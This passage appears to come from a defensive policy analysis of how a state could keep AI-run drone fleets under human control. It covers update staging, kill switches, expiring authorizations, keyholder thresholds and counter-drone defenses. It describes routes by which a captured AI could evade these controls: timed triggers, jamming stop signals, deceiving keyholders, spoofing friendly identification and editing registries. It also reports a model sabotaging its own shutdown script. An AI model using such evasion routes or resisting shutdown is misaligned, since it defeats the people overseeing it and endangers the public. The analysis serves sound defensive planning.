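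To guard against hidden triggers, the state could keep a fifth of its drones one version behind for three months, so that a flaw in the newest version could not affect the whole fleet. But an AI that wrote the updates would probably know the schedule and could set its trigger for the fourth month, when the held-back drones would have the update too.

**Several signing keys** prevent a single thief or dishonest employee from reaching the whole fleet. A drone might accept an update only if three of five officials had signed it, each with a key stored in a different place. The signatures don't stop errors if the officials sign whatever the supplier sends them. To catch hidden code, each official's team would have to build the program from its source code and check that the result matches the supplier's file. That check could have exposed the SolarWinds intrusion, because the hackers changed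 the product while the company's computers were building it.

Guidance models are harder to check. Reviewers can't read a neural network line by line, and retraining it rarely produces an identical file. They would also need the training data. Signatures from five officials would add little if they all relied on the same AI.

**Rollback** means returning to an earlier software version. Each drone could keep a protected copy of its old software and switch back to it if the new version failed to start. That would help drones in a depot, but a drone whose controls fail in flight will crash before it can switch back. An attacker might also use rollback to reinstall an old version with a known weakness. Designers often block downgrades for that reason, so a drone would need an exception for a short list of approved older versions. An intruder already in control of a machine can block the repair,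 and Makris warned that someone who took over a Unitree robot could disable software updates.

**Separate code bases** are different programs that do the same job. They make one mistake less likely to affect every drone, though the benefit is smaller than it sounds. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a simple missile-defense program, each written separately by a student, on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. If one AI model wrote all the versions, they would probably have even more in common, and a misaligned model could plant the same trigger in each.

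Manual fallback lets people keep working when the software or the link fails. Brovdi's crews did this in July 2025, though with drawbacks, because they had other drones and knew how to fly without the usual video. A state that relied on automation for years would lose those skills. If each ready drone in the example fleet needed its own pilot, flying them all at once would take 2,000 trained people.

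A button on the same screen is no help against hostile control, because the captured software determines what the button does. A physical switch that disconnects the main computer and leaves control to a simple radio receiver would be much better. The switch would have to work on drones whose software nobody can change over the air, and crews would have to practice using it.

### The case for fast updates

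Delaying a software update can get soldiers killed. When an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming, soldiers who rely on drones to scout ahead or stop an attack lose that protection until someone changes the software. The Russian volunteers reached version 53 of their software after about two years, or roughly one version every two weeks. According to The Record, the software's advantages include better resistance to false GPS signals. If each version had needed a three-week review, the next one would have been ready before the reviewers finished.

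Suppose a unit launches 200 attack drones a day and new jamming reduces its success rate from 40% to 10%. The unit then makes 60 fewer hits each day without a fix, so a ten-day review means 600 fewer. A commander whose troops are under fire will not accept that loss to avoid a 1% yearly risk.

The argument is strong against reviewing every update slowly, but it doesn't justify sending every update to the whole fleet at once. Jamming affects only the drones within its range, so the example state could send an urgent fix to the 2,000 drones in the affected sector and release it to the other 98,000 in the normal stages. If the update were ruinous, the state would lose 2% of its fleet. Units elsewhere would receive software that had already been used in combat.

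Radio frequencies and filters for false signals may need new settings every week, but the code that arms the warhead, selects targets or decides what to do when the link fails seldom needs to change. The state could also have each drone store that code separately and require more signatures to change it. As the CrowdStrike crash shows, even a settings file can disable a machine, so the drone would also have to reject values outside a safe range. CrowdStrike added a check of this kind six days after the crash.

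In a long war, commanders would be tempted to call every change urgent. The office that approves urgent fixes could tell the legislature each month how many it approved, how many drones received them, and how many of the fixes later passed a full review. If most updates took the urgent route, legislators would know that the slower route no longer protected the fleet.

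## Building a way to switch a fleet off

A government could equip its drones with a remote disable, a built-in means of stopping them from a distance, in case an AI takes command of them. The disable could exploit a deliberate weakness similar to the one that let a single faulty file crash 8.5 million computers in 2024. It has to work even after the AI has taken control of the drones' software, and neither an enemy nor the AI should be able to use it before the government does.

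### Four designs

A stop signal is a coded radio message that makes a drone land or disarm. An expiring authorization lets a drone operate until a set time, after which it stops unless humans have renewed the authorization. A physical lock blocks something the drone needs, such as the firing circuit of its warhead, until a person turns a key or enters a code. Withdrawing a service means that an outside supplier cuts off something the drone already depends on, such as a satellite link, so no extra device is needed.

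The entries in the table are inferences from how each design works.

| Design | When the link is jammed | Who holds the keys | Main weakness against a captured fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | The drone hears nothing and carries on | Whoever can sign the message | The AI can jam the signal itself |
| Expiring authorization | The drone works until its permission runs out | Whoever signs the renewals | The AI can attack before the deadline |
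| Physical lock | No effect | The unit with the key or code | Nobody can close it again after launch |
| Withdrawn service | The drone loses the service anyway | The company or state that runs the service | No effect on drones that can do without it |

Jamming blocks stop signals, so an AI that captured a drone fleet and also ran the army's jammers could prevent anyone from switching its drones off. Jamming drones that need fresh permission to keep operating would shut them down, which would help a foreign enemy but not the AI.

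Every design except the last fails if the drone's main computer decides whether to obey. The check has to run on a separate circuit that controls power to the motors or the detonator and that nobody can update over the air. A crew with a soldering iron could still remove the circuit, but doing this on thousands of drones would take long enough for others to notice.

A stop signal also works only on drones that receive it. If it reaches 60% of the example fleet, the other 40,000 drones can still fly. Only 2% of the fleet is loaded and ready, so about 800 of those could attack immediately. The signal would miss drones that fly in radio silence, take orders only through an optical fiber or are behind a hill. It would also miss drones that are switched off in a depot, though these could check for a stop order each time they start.

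### Nuclear locks, stolen harvesters and buses in a mine

The oldest precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock on American nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. The lock needs no radio link to the bomb, because the code reaches the crew through the chain of command and somebody enters it. But the lock only controls the start of an attack, and nobody can recall an American ballistic missile in flight.

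The armed forces resisted these locks most where communication was least certain. American missile submarines went without coded locks until the 1990s, partly because a submerged crew might never receive the code. British submarine commanders can still launch without a code from London. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Autonomous drones present the same problem as submarines, because buyers want them for places where no message gets through.

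A remote lock worked against thieves in 2022. CNN reported that May that Russian soldiers had taken 27 pieces of John Deere farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of the combine harvesters traveled more than 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely and would not start. CNN relied on a local businessman for much of this. He also said that the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock. Such people exist, and in 2017 Vice described American farmers who repaired their own tractors with pirated software from Eastern Europe. The harvester lock had to hold only against people with no access to the manufacturer, whereas an AI that wrote the drones' software would know far more about the drones' lock than a thief would.

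A machine can also have an off switch its owner never asked for. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, drove two electric buses into a mine to isolate them from outside signals and examined their electronics. It found that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one, could reach the controls for the battery and power supply over a mobile network, and so could in theory stop the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates over the air. Movia, a Danish operator with more than 200 Yutong buses, started looking for ways to fix the vulnerability. Nobody has shown that Yutong ever stopped a bus this way, and remote access for maintenance is common in modern vehicles. But a state that buys drones should test for such access before it designs its own switch, because an AI would look for whichever switch was easiest to use.

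### The block on Russian use of Starlink

In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian troops in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. Russia had obtained terminals through third countries and opened accounts in other people's names, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Its soldiers used the terminals to connect their units and, from late 2025, to steer attack drones by live video to targets 50 to 250 kilometers behind the front. The satellite link made the drones hard to jam. On January 27 one of these drones reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

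The block came in two steps. By January 31, terminals in Ukraine lost their signal when moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour, which cut off drones in flight but left stationary terminals working. SpaceX then disconnected every terminal that was not on a whitelist of approved devices. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians did so at public service centers.

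Internet traffic is the best independent evidence that the block worked. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% on February 4, according to figures from the internet analyst Doug Madory in Fakty's *Аналитики привели доказательства того, что Россия не смогла обойти блокировку Starlink* (2026). Data from the network company Cloudflare are consistent with this, and traffic had not recovered by mid-March. Some of the lost traffic was probably Ukrainian. In Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, the Ukrainian defense adviser Serhii Beskrestnov admitted that Ukrainian soldiers who had not listed their private terminals had problems too.

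The effect on the fighting is much less clear. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on February 1 and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180, so the first day may have been unusually violent. One estimate is that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week, while a more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometers. NATO officials credited the block for these gains, although Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. Ukrainian officers disagreed with each other at the time about the block's effect. A drone commander near Zaporizhzhia said the Russians there "have been cut off completely", while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps noticed no change. A retired major quoted in UNIAN's *После отключения терминалов Starlink для РФ трафик резко упал* thought Russian attacks became poorer in quality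 but no less frequent.

Russian units switched to radios, field telephone cables and dishes aimed at Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites. In RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback*, the Ukrainian analyst Viktor Kevlyuk said these dishes are easier to find and hit because they all have to face the same part of the sky and cannot move while in use. Losing Starlink slowed the army and left it more exposed, but did not stop it.

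Beskrestnov makes a much larger claim about the sea. He says Russia had built naval drones for a big campaign in 2026, and that the block ruined it because no other link worked reliably near the Ukrainian coast. Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026* and Khomenko's *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia's Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign* both report this on his word, and neither cites a Russian document or a second official. Russia does appear to have working boats and has launched few of them. His explanation fits this, but so would ordinary delays in training crews or Ukrainian attacks on the bases.

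The claim became harder to accept in full on June 24, when Ukraine's navy said it had helped destroy three Russian naval drones before they reached the coast. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* quotes Beskrestnov as saying they carried Starlink terminals. If he is right, the block did not reach every boat, and "disrupted" describes the result better than "halted".

Russia found ways onto the whitelist. Thubron's *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* describes advertisements offering civilians in Ukraine money to register terminals in their own names. Fakty reports that Russia also pressured the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war to do so. When the authorities expose one of these people, they block every terminal that person registered. These methods can't restore a network of thousands of terminals, but they can provide enough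 for a few boats. An AI with access to the registration system could add terminals to the whitelist itself, without bribing anyone.

### When the same switch hit Ukraine

The February block left a speed limit in place for ordinary terminals. Ukraine's military drones were exempt because they used special accounts on Starshield, the military version of the network. On the night of October 14, 2026, those exemptions stopped working properly. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that drones from various units began losing their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometers an hour. Whoever controls a list of friendly users can also remove an ally from it.

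Ukraine's defense minister reported Starlink back at full speed on October 24, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*. President Volodymyr Zelensky reported new limits on November 12, and SpaceX denied making any change. VOA's Ukrainian service reported that by late November the connection was back to normal over land Ukraine controlled, but not over occupied territory.

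Commanders described lost drones and canceled missions. Zelensky said the limits had stopped 2,000 Bars interceptor drones from working, according to UA.News' *The issue of restricting Starshield's operations in Ukraine remains unresolved, says Senik*. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found a smaller effect overall. Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones before the October limits and about 74% during them, according to Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses*. Other defenses, such as fighter jets, may have partly made up for the limits, at greater cost and with some risk to pilots.

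Seven weeks later it was still unclear who had given the order. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) traced it to the White House, citing unnamed sources. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, first said the US military and ultimately the president decide on Starshield limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to the company's terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was SpaceX's, according to a letter from senior Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Musk later said he had ordered a restriction, but only on commercial Starlink, because Ukraine was using it for attacks. According to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026), SpaceX told Kyiv the cause was technical. On December 1 a NATO official said the alliance still could not tell where the decisions were being made.

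Part of the confusion comes from the contract, under which Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's service, the Pentagon manages it and SpaceX runs it, so each party can blame another. Bellini reports in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the October disruption. If an AI had removed the exemptions, officials would probably have spent those weeks blaming one another too. A switch needs a record of every use, with the names of the people who approved it, that the switch's operators can't edit. The senators later asked SpaceX for nearly the same record.

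### Why states see a switch as a gift to the enemy

Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they keep working after the enemy cuts their communications link. A stop signal makes the weapon depend on a link again, and it requires a secret key that an enemy could steal. One stolen key might ground the example fleet in the first minute of a war. Jamming is far less dangerous because it affects only the drones within range.

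The October limits showed that the fear applies to allies as well. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) quotes Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen as saying that without these satellites Ukraine and other European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens". In 2025 several European governments had already faced questions about whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the plane had no kill switch, but did not mention that owners need spare parts, software and mission data from the United States to keep the planes useful.

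Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the US House Intelligence Committee, objects to a company holding the switch. Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* reports that he told the director of national intelligence that the committee "cannot authorize funds" for systems that "the government will not fully control". In a public letter to Musk, Himes (2026) wrote that using the commercial satellites did not entitle SpaceX to change the service on its own.

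These objections are strong against a switch held by a foreign government or a supplier, but weaker against one held by a state's own institutions, because the state already accepts comparable risks with its nuclear codes. The remaining objection is the military one, that an enemy might copy, jam or capture the switch. Expiring authorization is the most promising answer to it.

### Whether expiring authorization resolves the conflict

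Suppose each drone stores a permission with an end date, and a separate circuit prevents the warhead from arming after that date. Each batch of drones can be renewed with a short signed code, which can reach the launch crew by telephone cable, courier or paper. A small attack drone flies for only minutes, so it needs a valid permission at launch but no link in the air. An enemy could not stop the drones by jamming every radio at the front. They would have to block every route to the crews for the whole length of the permission.

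The time between renewals involves a trade-off. The table assumes that an AI captures the example fleet just after a renewal, that humans refuse the next one, and that deceived crews add 2,000 loaded drones each day to the 2,000 already prepared.

| Permission lasts | Drones the AI could launch before it ends | How long an enemy must block all renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,000 | Up to 1 day |
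| 1 week | 16,000 | Up to 1 week |
| 30 days | 62,000 | Up to 30 days |

In every row the AI can launch the first 2,000 drones within the first hour, so an expiry date does little against a quick coup. An expiry date would stop the AI from using the drones to hold power for months afterward, provided the AI could not produce valid codes or build new drones without the circuit.

Armies have accepted weapons that expire. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, often a battery that runs flat, must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. Commanders had reason to agree, since their own troops might have to cross the same ground. A drone warhead could use a similar battery that people have to replace twice a year. There would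 be no code to steal, but the battery would take far too long to run down in an emergency, and an AI that ran the supply depots could order the replacements.

The scheme works badly for weapons that wait alone for a long time. A drone boat on a two-month patrol, or attack drones hidden in a truck near an enemy airfield, would need either permission that lasts the whole mission or a communications link to renew it. States will want exceptions for these weapons. Legislators could cap the number of drones with long permissions, because the threat grows with their number.

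An enemy could also attack the people who sign. If bombs killed enough keyholders in the first hour of a war, the fleet would stop working when its permissions ran out. The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and President Dwight Eisenhower let some commanders use them without his order if an attack cut them off from him. Each keyholder would need named successors, though each successor would be another person who could be deceived. Letting permissions last a week in peacetime and a month in war would make the problem less severe, if the keyholders themselves had to approve the change.

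The drone also has to keep track of the date. If its clock takes the time from satellites, someone who fakes the signal can stop an old permission from expiring, so the separate circuit needs its own clock and battery. These add to the drone's price, but much less than a secure radio would.

Expiring authorization therefore resolves the concern about jamming for most small drones. It does not protect the state from a surprise attack on its keyholders, or anyone from what a captured fleet can do in the first hours after its capture.

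### Three keys out of five

One keyholder could be bribed, killed or fooled, so a state would want several. Take a stop signal that needs any three of five keyholders. Suppose each acts when needed with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Three can be chosen from five in ten ways and four in five ways, so the chance that at least three act is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

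and the switch works 94% of the time. If an attacker can wrongly induce each keyholder to act with probability 0.05, the same formula gives a false stop in 0.12% of attempts.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Works when needed | False stop per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

Three is a reasonable compromise, but with a 0.12% chance each time, an enemy who made a fresh attempt every day for a year would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Keyholders should report failed attempts to one another, so that the attacker's odds get worse with each failure.

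The calculation is different for renewals, because an expiring authorization needs signatures to keep the fleet running. If each official again has a 0.8 chance of signing, fewer than three would sign in 6% of weeks, and the whole fleet's authorization would lapse by accident about three times a year. Officials would sign a routine form more reliably than they would act in a crisis, but they should still have several chances to sign. Three separate signing days before each deadline would cut the risk of an accidental lapse to about 1% a year.

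The assumption of independence matters more than any of these numbers. If there is a 20% chance that all five keyholders rely on the same AI adviser and it talks them out of acting, the switch works only 75% of the time. If there is a 1% chance that one forged intelligence report convinces all of them to press, false stops rise almost tenfold, to about 1.1% of attempts. The state should choose people who get their information from different sources. A defense minister, a senior judge, an opposition leader, a retired general and the head of the audit office would be harder to fool all at once than five officers from one headquarters. Vitalik Buterin's plan for AI chips goes further by giving the signatures to international bodies, but few states would accept that for their weapons.

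### An AI with access to the switch

An AI that commands the fleet may also run the system that manages the keys. If software generates the codes, delivers the renewal forms and checks the signatures, whoever controls that software can authorise the fleet without the keyholders. Keyholders should therefore carry their keys in simple devices with no network connection, and a circuit in each drone should check all the signatures. A staff officer who has to collect three signatures every week will eventually find this inconvenient and suggest that the AI collect them, and later that it sign for anyone on holiday.

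The AI could also try to persuade the keyholders not to use their keys. In a crisis they would ask what is happening, and the AI might have the only complete picture. It could tell them that the strange drone movements are an exercise, or that an enemy wants them to shut down the fleet just before an invasion. The second story would be hard to dismiss, because an enemy would want that. Keyholders could commit in advance to stopping the fleet, whatever explanation they are given, if certain conditions occur, such as drones firing on their own side or a headquarters failing to answer by paper code.

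Early evidence suggests that AI models sometimes resist being switched off. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model math problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. The test took place in a small, artificial setting. The model may only have been trying to finish its task, but its reason makes little difference to a keyholder who needs to shut it down.

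The worst use of a switch would be against loyal forces. An AI that had captured a tenth of the example fleet could use the switch to stop the 1,800 ready drones still under human command, removing all of its opposition at once. Without a switch, the humans would still have those drones. The false-stop rate therefore matters more in this case than whether the switch works.

Dividing the switch would reduce this danger. Each quarter of the fleet could have its own five keyholders and secret codes, so one successful deception would stop 25,000 drones and leave 75,000 working. But stopping the whole fleet would then require all four groups to act, and if each group has a 94% chance of acting, the chance that all four do falls to 79%. A state would accept that lower chance if it feared a false stop more than a captured fleet. If it feared capture more, it would keep a single set of keys.

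The state could also practice by having the keyholders send the stop signal to 500 randomly chosen drones once a month, on a day the operators did not know in advance, and count how many stopped. A sample of that size would show, to within about four percentage points, what share of the whole fleet would stop. If only 300 stopped, a signal to the whole fleet would leave about 40,000 drones flying, and the state could repair the receivers before it needed them.

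## Using counter-drone defenses against a state's own drones

If a stop signal left 40,000 drones flying, people would have to bring them down by force. The equipment for this exists, and armies, airports and police forces are buying more of it. Almost all of it is meant to be used against a foreign enemy, a criminal or a careless hobbyist, and some of it would be controlled from the same headquarters as a captured fleet.

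### From detection to defeat

A defender has to find a drone, work out whose it is and then stop it, usually with different equipment for each step. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* gives typical ranges for this equipment.

Radar can detect a small drone about 10 kilometers away, but it needs a clear line of sight, and operators can mistake birds or swaying trees for drones. Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot from up to 4 kilometers away. Ordinary cameras work up to about 3 kilometers in good light, and thermal cameras up to about 2. Microphones can recognize the sound of a drone's motors and cost little, but city noise interferes with them.

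These distances leave little time. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour crosses the radar's 10-kilometer range in six minutes, and a jet-powered one at 400 kilometers an hour crosses it in 90 seconds. In that time, someone has to compare the drone with expected flights, look at it through a camera, or check whether it sends a coded reply identifying it as friendly.

The table shows the main ways to stop a drone. The last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

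| Method | Reach | Against a drone that needs no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, which drowns the pilot's signal in noise | 1.5 to 3 km; 500 m for handheld jammers | No effect |
| Takeover, which imitates the pilot's commands | Similar to jamming | No effect |
| False navigation signals, which imitate satellites | Varies | Works only if the drone relies on satellite navigation |
| Nets fired from a launcher | 90 m | Works |
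| Guns | Short | Works, but misses fall back to earth |
| Interceptor drones and missiles | About 10 km | Works, if radar or cameras find the drone |
| Lasers | Few in service | Works, after tens of seconds on one target |
| Microwaves, which destroy electronics | Few in service | Works, and may hit several drones at once |

If an AI steers a captured drone by radio, jamming cuts it off just as it would cut off a human pilot. But the AI could first change what the drone does when it loses its link, or choose drones that operate without a radio link.

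Many drones already work without a radio link. Some follow a programmed route, and others are controlled through an optical fiber that they trail behind them. A Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that fiber-guided drones made up 20 to 30% of Russian flights in his sector. Hezbollah has adopted them in Lebanon, where they have killed Israeli soldiers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026), they cost a couple of hundred dollars, fly so low that radar barely detects them, and evade jammers and some lasers. But they leave a physical trail, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes some recent success in countering them.

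### Interception rates and costs

Ukraine has more experience stopping drones than any other country, and its results depend heavily on the type of drone. In October 2026 it stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75%, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The rate was 89% for conventional Shaheds and 66% for jet-powered ones. From November 22 to 28 it stopped 77% of jet-powered drones and 91% of the others, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week*. The others included decoys, so that week's overall rate of 83% is not directly comparable with October's 75%.

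Speed is the main problem. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that Ukraine intercepted nearly 60% of one jet-powered model over three months, whereas it once stopped about 95% of conventional Shaheds. Soldiers cited in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) say some jet-powered drones are too fast for the interceptor drones that worked against earlier models. Ukraine now relies partly on F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters to intercept the faster drones.

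Ukraine says it stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones at the front in one week, or about 91%. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the General Staff did not say which weapons stopped them, and that one week is a short sample.

All these counts come from the Ukrainian military, which wants to reassure the public and show allies that their weapons work. It also wants more missiles, which gives it some reason to admit failures. Bohdan Dolintse, an aviation expert quoted in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), claimed that 95 to 99% of conventional drones are intercepted. The General Staff's figure of 89 to 91% is safer to use, because the military reports it despite having reasons to overstate its success.

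Even a high interception rate lets many drones through. On the night of November 21, Ukraine stopped 161 of 186 drones, yet drones struck 18 places and debris fell on six more, according to UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026). Earlier that month, Ukraine stopped 154 of 193, about 80%, and recorded strikes in 26 places.

Israel reported a far better result in June 2025, when Iran launched about 1,000 drones at it over 12 days and the Israeli military counted a single damaging hit. Those drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometers, which gave Israeli and allied aircraft hours to intercept them. Hezbollah's fiber-guided drones are launched from much closer. A captured state fleet would launch from depots inside the country, so Hezbollah's attacks are the better guide.

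The cost of stopping a drone depends on the hit rate as well as the price of the shot. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and 80% of them hit, each drone stopped costs $3,750. That is two and a half times the price of a basic Molniya, which the defense adviser Serhii Beskrestnov put at about $1,500 in May 2026, but a small fraction of the price of a Lancet, which may cost $68,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, as much as 800 of the $5,000 drones that the Pentagon buys. Lasers could have the lowest cost per shot. In 2022 Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, claimed that his country's laser cost $3.50 per shot, but that could cover only the electricity, not the machine.

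Airports and cities have much less experience stopping drones. In September 2025 drones closed Denmark's Aalborg Airport for about three hours, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Danish authorities "will be able to shoot down drones" after latest incursions*. The government faced criticism for letting drones fly for hours, and the trade site DK Havenergi reports that Danish police and soldiers are not allowed to shoot down unknown drones that seem harmless.

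American officials counted more than 600 drones entering restricted airspace around World Cup venues by June 20, 2026, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). The agencies used that count to justify a new rule, but it doesn't measure how many drones they stopped. They did seize some, according to Holland & Knight's *Drones And National Security* (2026). Most of the pilots were probably hobbyists, so these incidents are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against a coordinated attack. Europe's counter-drone programs are behind schedule, and only a third will deliver by 2030, according to a leaked assessment described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

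### Interceptors for 100,000 drones

If the whole example fleet attacks and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, firing one interceptor at each drone lets a fifth of the fleet through. Firing a second at each remaining drone stops four-fifths of those, if a first miss doesn't make a second miss more likely.

| Interceptors per drone | Interceptors used | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
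| One | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Two, launched together | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Two, the second only after a miss | 120,000 | 4,000 |
| Three, launched together | 300,000 | 800 |

Firing another interceptor only if the first one misses saves 80,000 interceptors, but a drone launched from a nearby depot may arrive too soon for defenders to wait and see whether the first one hits.

Misses also tend to have a common cause. If 10,000 of the drones were too fast to catch, and the defenders hit enough of the others to average 80% overall, a second interceptor would leave about 11,000 drones flying, rather than the 4,000 left if misses were independent. Ukraine's trouble intercepting jet-powered drones suggests that shared causes are the more realistic case.

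A factory the size of the example state's drone plant would need 40 months to build 200,000 interceptors. By then, the state's fleet would have grown to about 183,000 drones, even if the plant's output stayed constant.

On the first day, however, the AI could launch only the 2,000 drones that crews had already prepared. The state's 4,000 interceptors would stop all but 80 of those if they were in the right place. If the state had instead spread them evenly among 50 towns, each town would have 80. The AI could then send all 2,000 drones to one town, where the interceptors would stop about 64 and the other 1,936 would get through.

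Covering every possible target is very expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that protecting one typical base with a combined system of radars, jammers and interceptors would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year for support. Most of the equipment would need replacing after four or five years. At that price, protecting all 824 American military installations would cost about $61 billion, not including any defenses for towns. The office warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm even this defense.

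### When the attacker has the right codes

A counter-drone system has to ignore friendly drones, or it would shoot down police, ambulance and army machines. A captured drone would still be listed as friendly and could still give the right coded reply, so a more accurate identification system would let it pass more reliably.

Denmark's emergency measures in 2025 show how entrenched this assumption is. Ahead of a European summit, the government banned civilian drones for five days so that nobody could confuse hostile drones with legal ones. According to RBC-Ukraine, the ban did not cover military, police or emergency drones. That was sensible against a foreign intruder, but if someone had captured the state's own drones, those drones would have been almost the only ones allowed to fly.

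The sensors may be no more independent than the codes. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) calls for AI-powered command software that joins sensors and weapons, and for countries to link these systems. This is militarily useful because a single radar detects a low-flying drone only briefly, while a network can track it from place to place and assign the nearest weapon. But an AI with access to the software could erase the captured drones from every screen, or fill the screens with false ones so that defenders used up their interceptors. Buterin had a similar worry about top-down defenses.

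A town could reduce this risk by keeping a display that shows what its own radar and cameras detect before the national software processes it. It would also need a way for two or three local officials, acting together, to remove the friendly label from a drone manually. Removing a label wrongly in peacetime might bring down an air ambulance's drone, so the officials would need clear evidence, such as drones attacking people or flying where no agency would explain their presence.

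### Who may legally stop a drone

Until December 2025, local police in the United States could detect a suspicious drone but could not jam or seize it without risking a violation of federal aviation and communications laws. The SAFER SKIES Act gave trained state and local officers the power to do both until December 31, 2031, according to Phelps Dunbar's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks* (2026).

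The detailed rules took effect in July 2026. Officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators, but they must complete a two-week course at the FBI's training center in Alabama to disable one. Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that someone with only the online certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1.

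Governors and businesses both want more counter-drone training. Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, reports that 29 governors asked for it in October. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that a single training site is an unnecessary bottleneck. The chamber represents companies that own exposed power plants and factories. Those companies cannot defend these sites against drones themselves, because the rules certify only public officers and employees, not contractors.

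The rules also give the federal government detailed information about local defenses. Before disabling drones in an operation, an agency must file a notice through a federal website, and it must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of switching the equipment on. Air traffic controllers need that warning because a jammer can interfere with aircraft. But an AI with access to these systems would have the location of every legal defense, and could remove officers from the database of people allowed to use the equipment. A second certifying body, run by the states with its own records, would make such removals harder.

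The approved equipment is a more basic problem. The first approved list for local police was expected to contain only radio methods, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*. These suit prisons, where smugglers fly ordinary commercial drones, but they would not stop drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable or flying a programmed route. Even radio methods face opposition. The Federal Communications Commission issued waivers for them, described in its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, and the mobile operators' association asked it to reconsider, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The operators have a commercial interest in clear frequencies, but the public also needs them for emergency calls.

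European law varies by country. The European Commission found that some member states have no national rules, and that infrastructure operators typically may not stop a threatening drone. Mostly, only soldiers and specialized police may jam drones, send them false signals or shoot them. Latvia's parliament, however, voted in December 2025 to let security guards at ports, airports and power facilities shoot down drones that may threaten them, according to The Baltic Times' *Security services will have right to shoot down drones* (2025).

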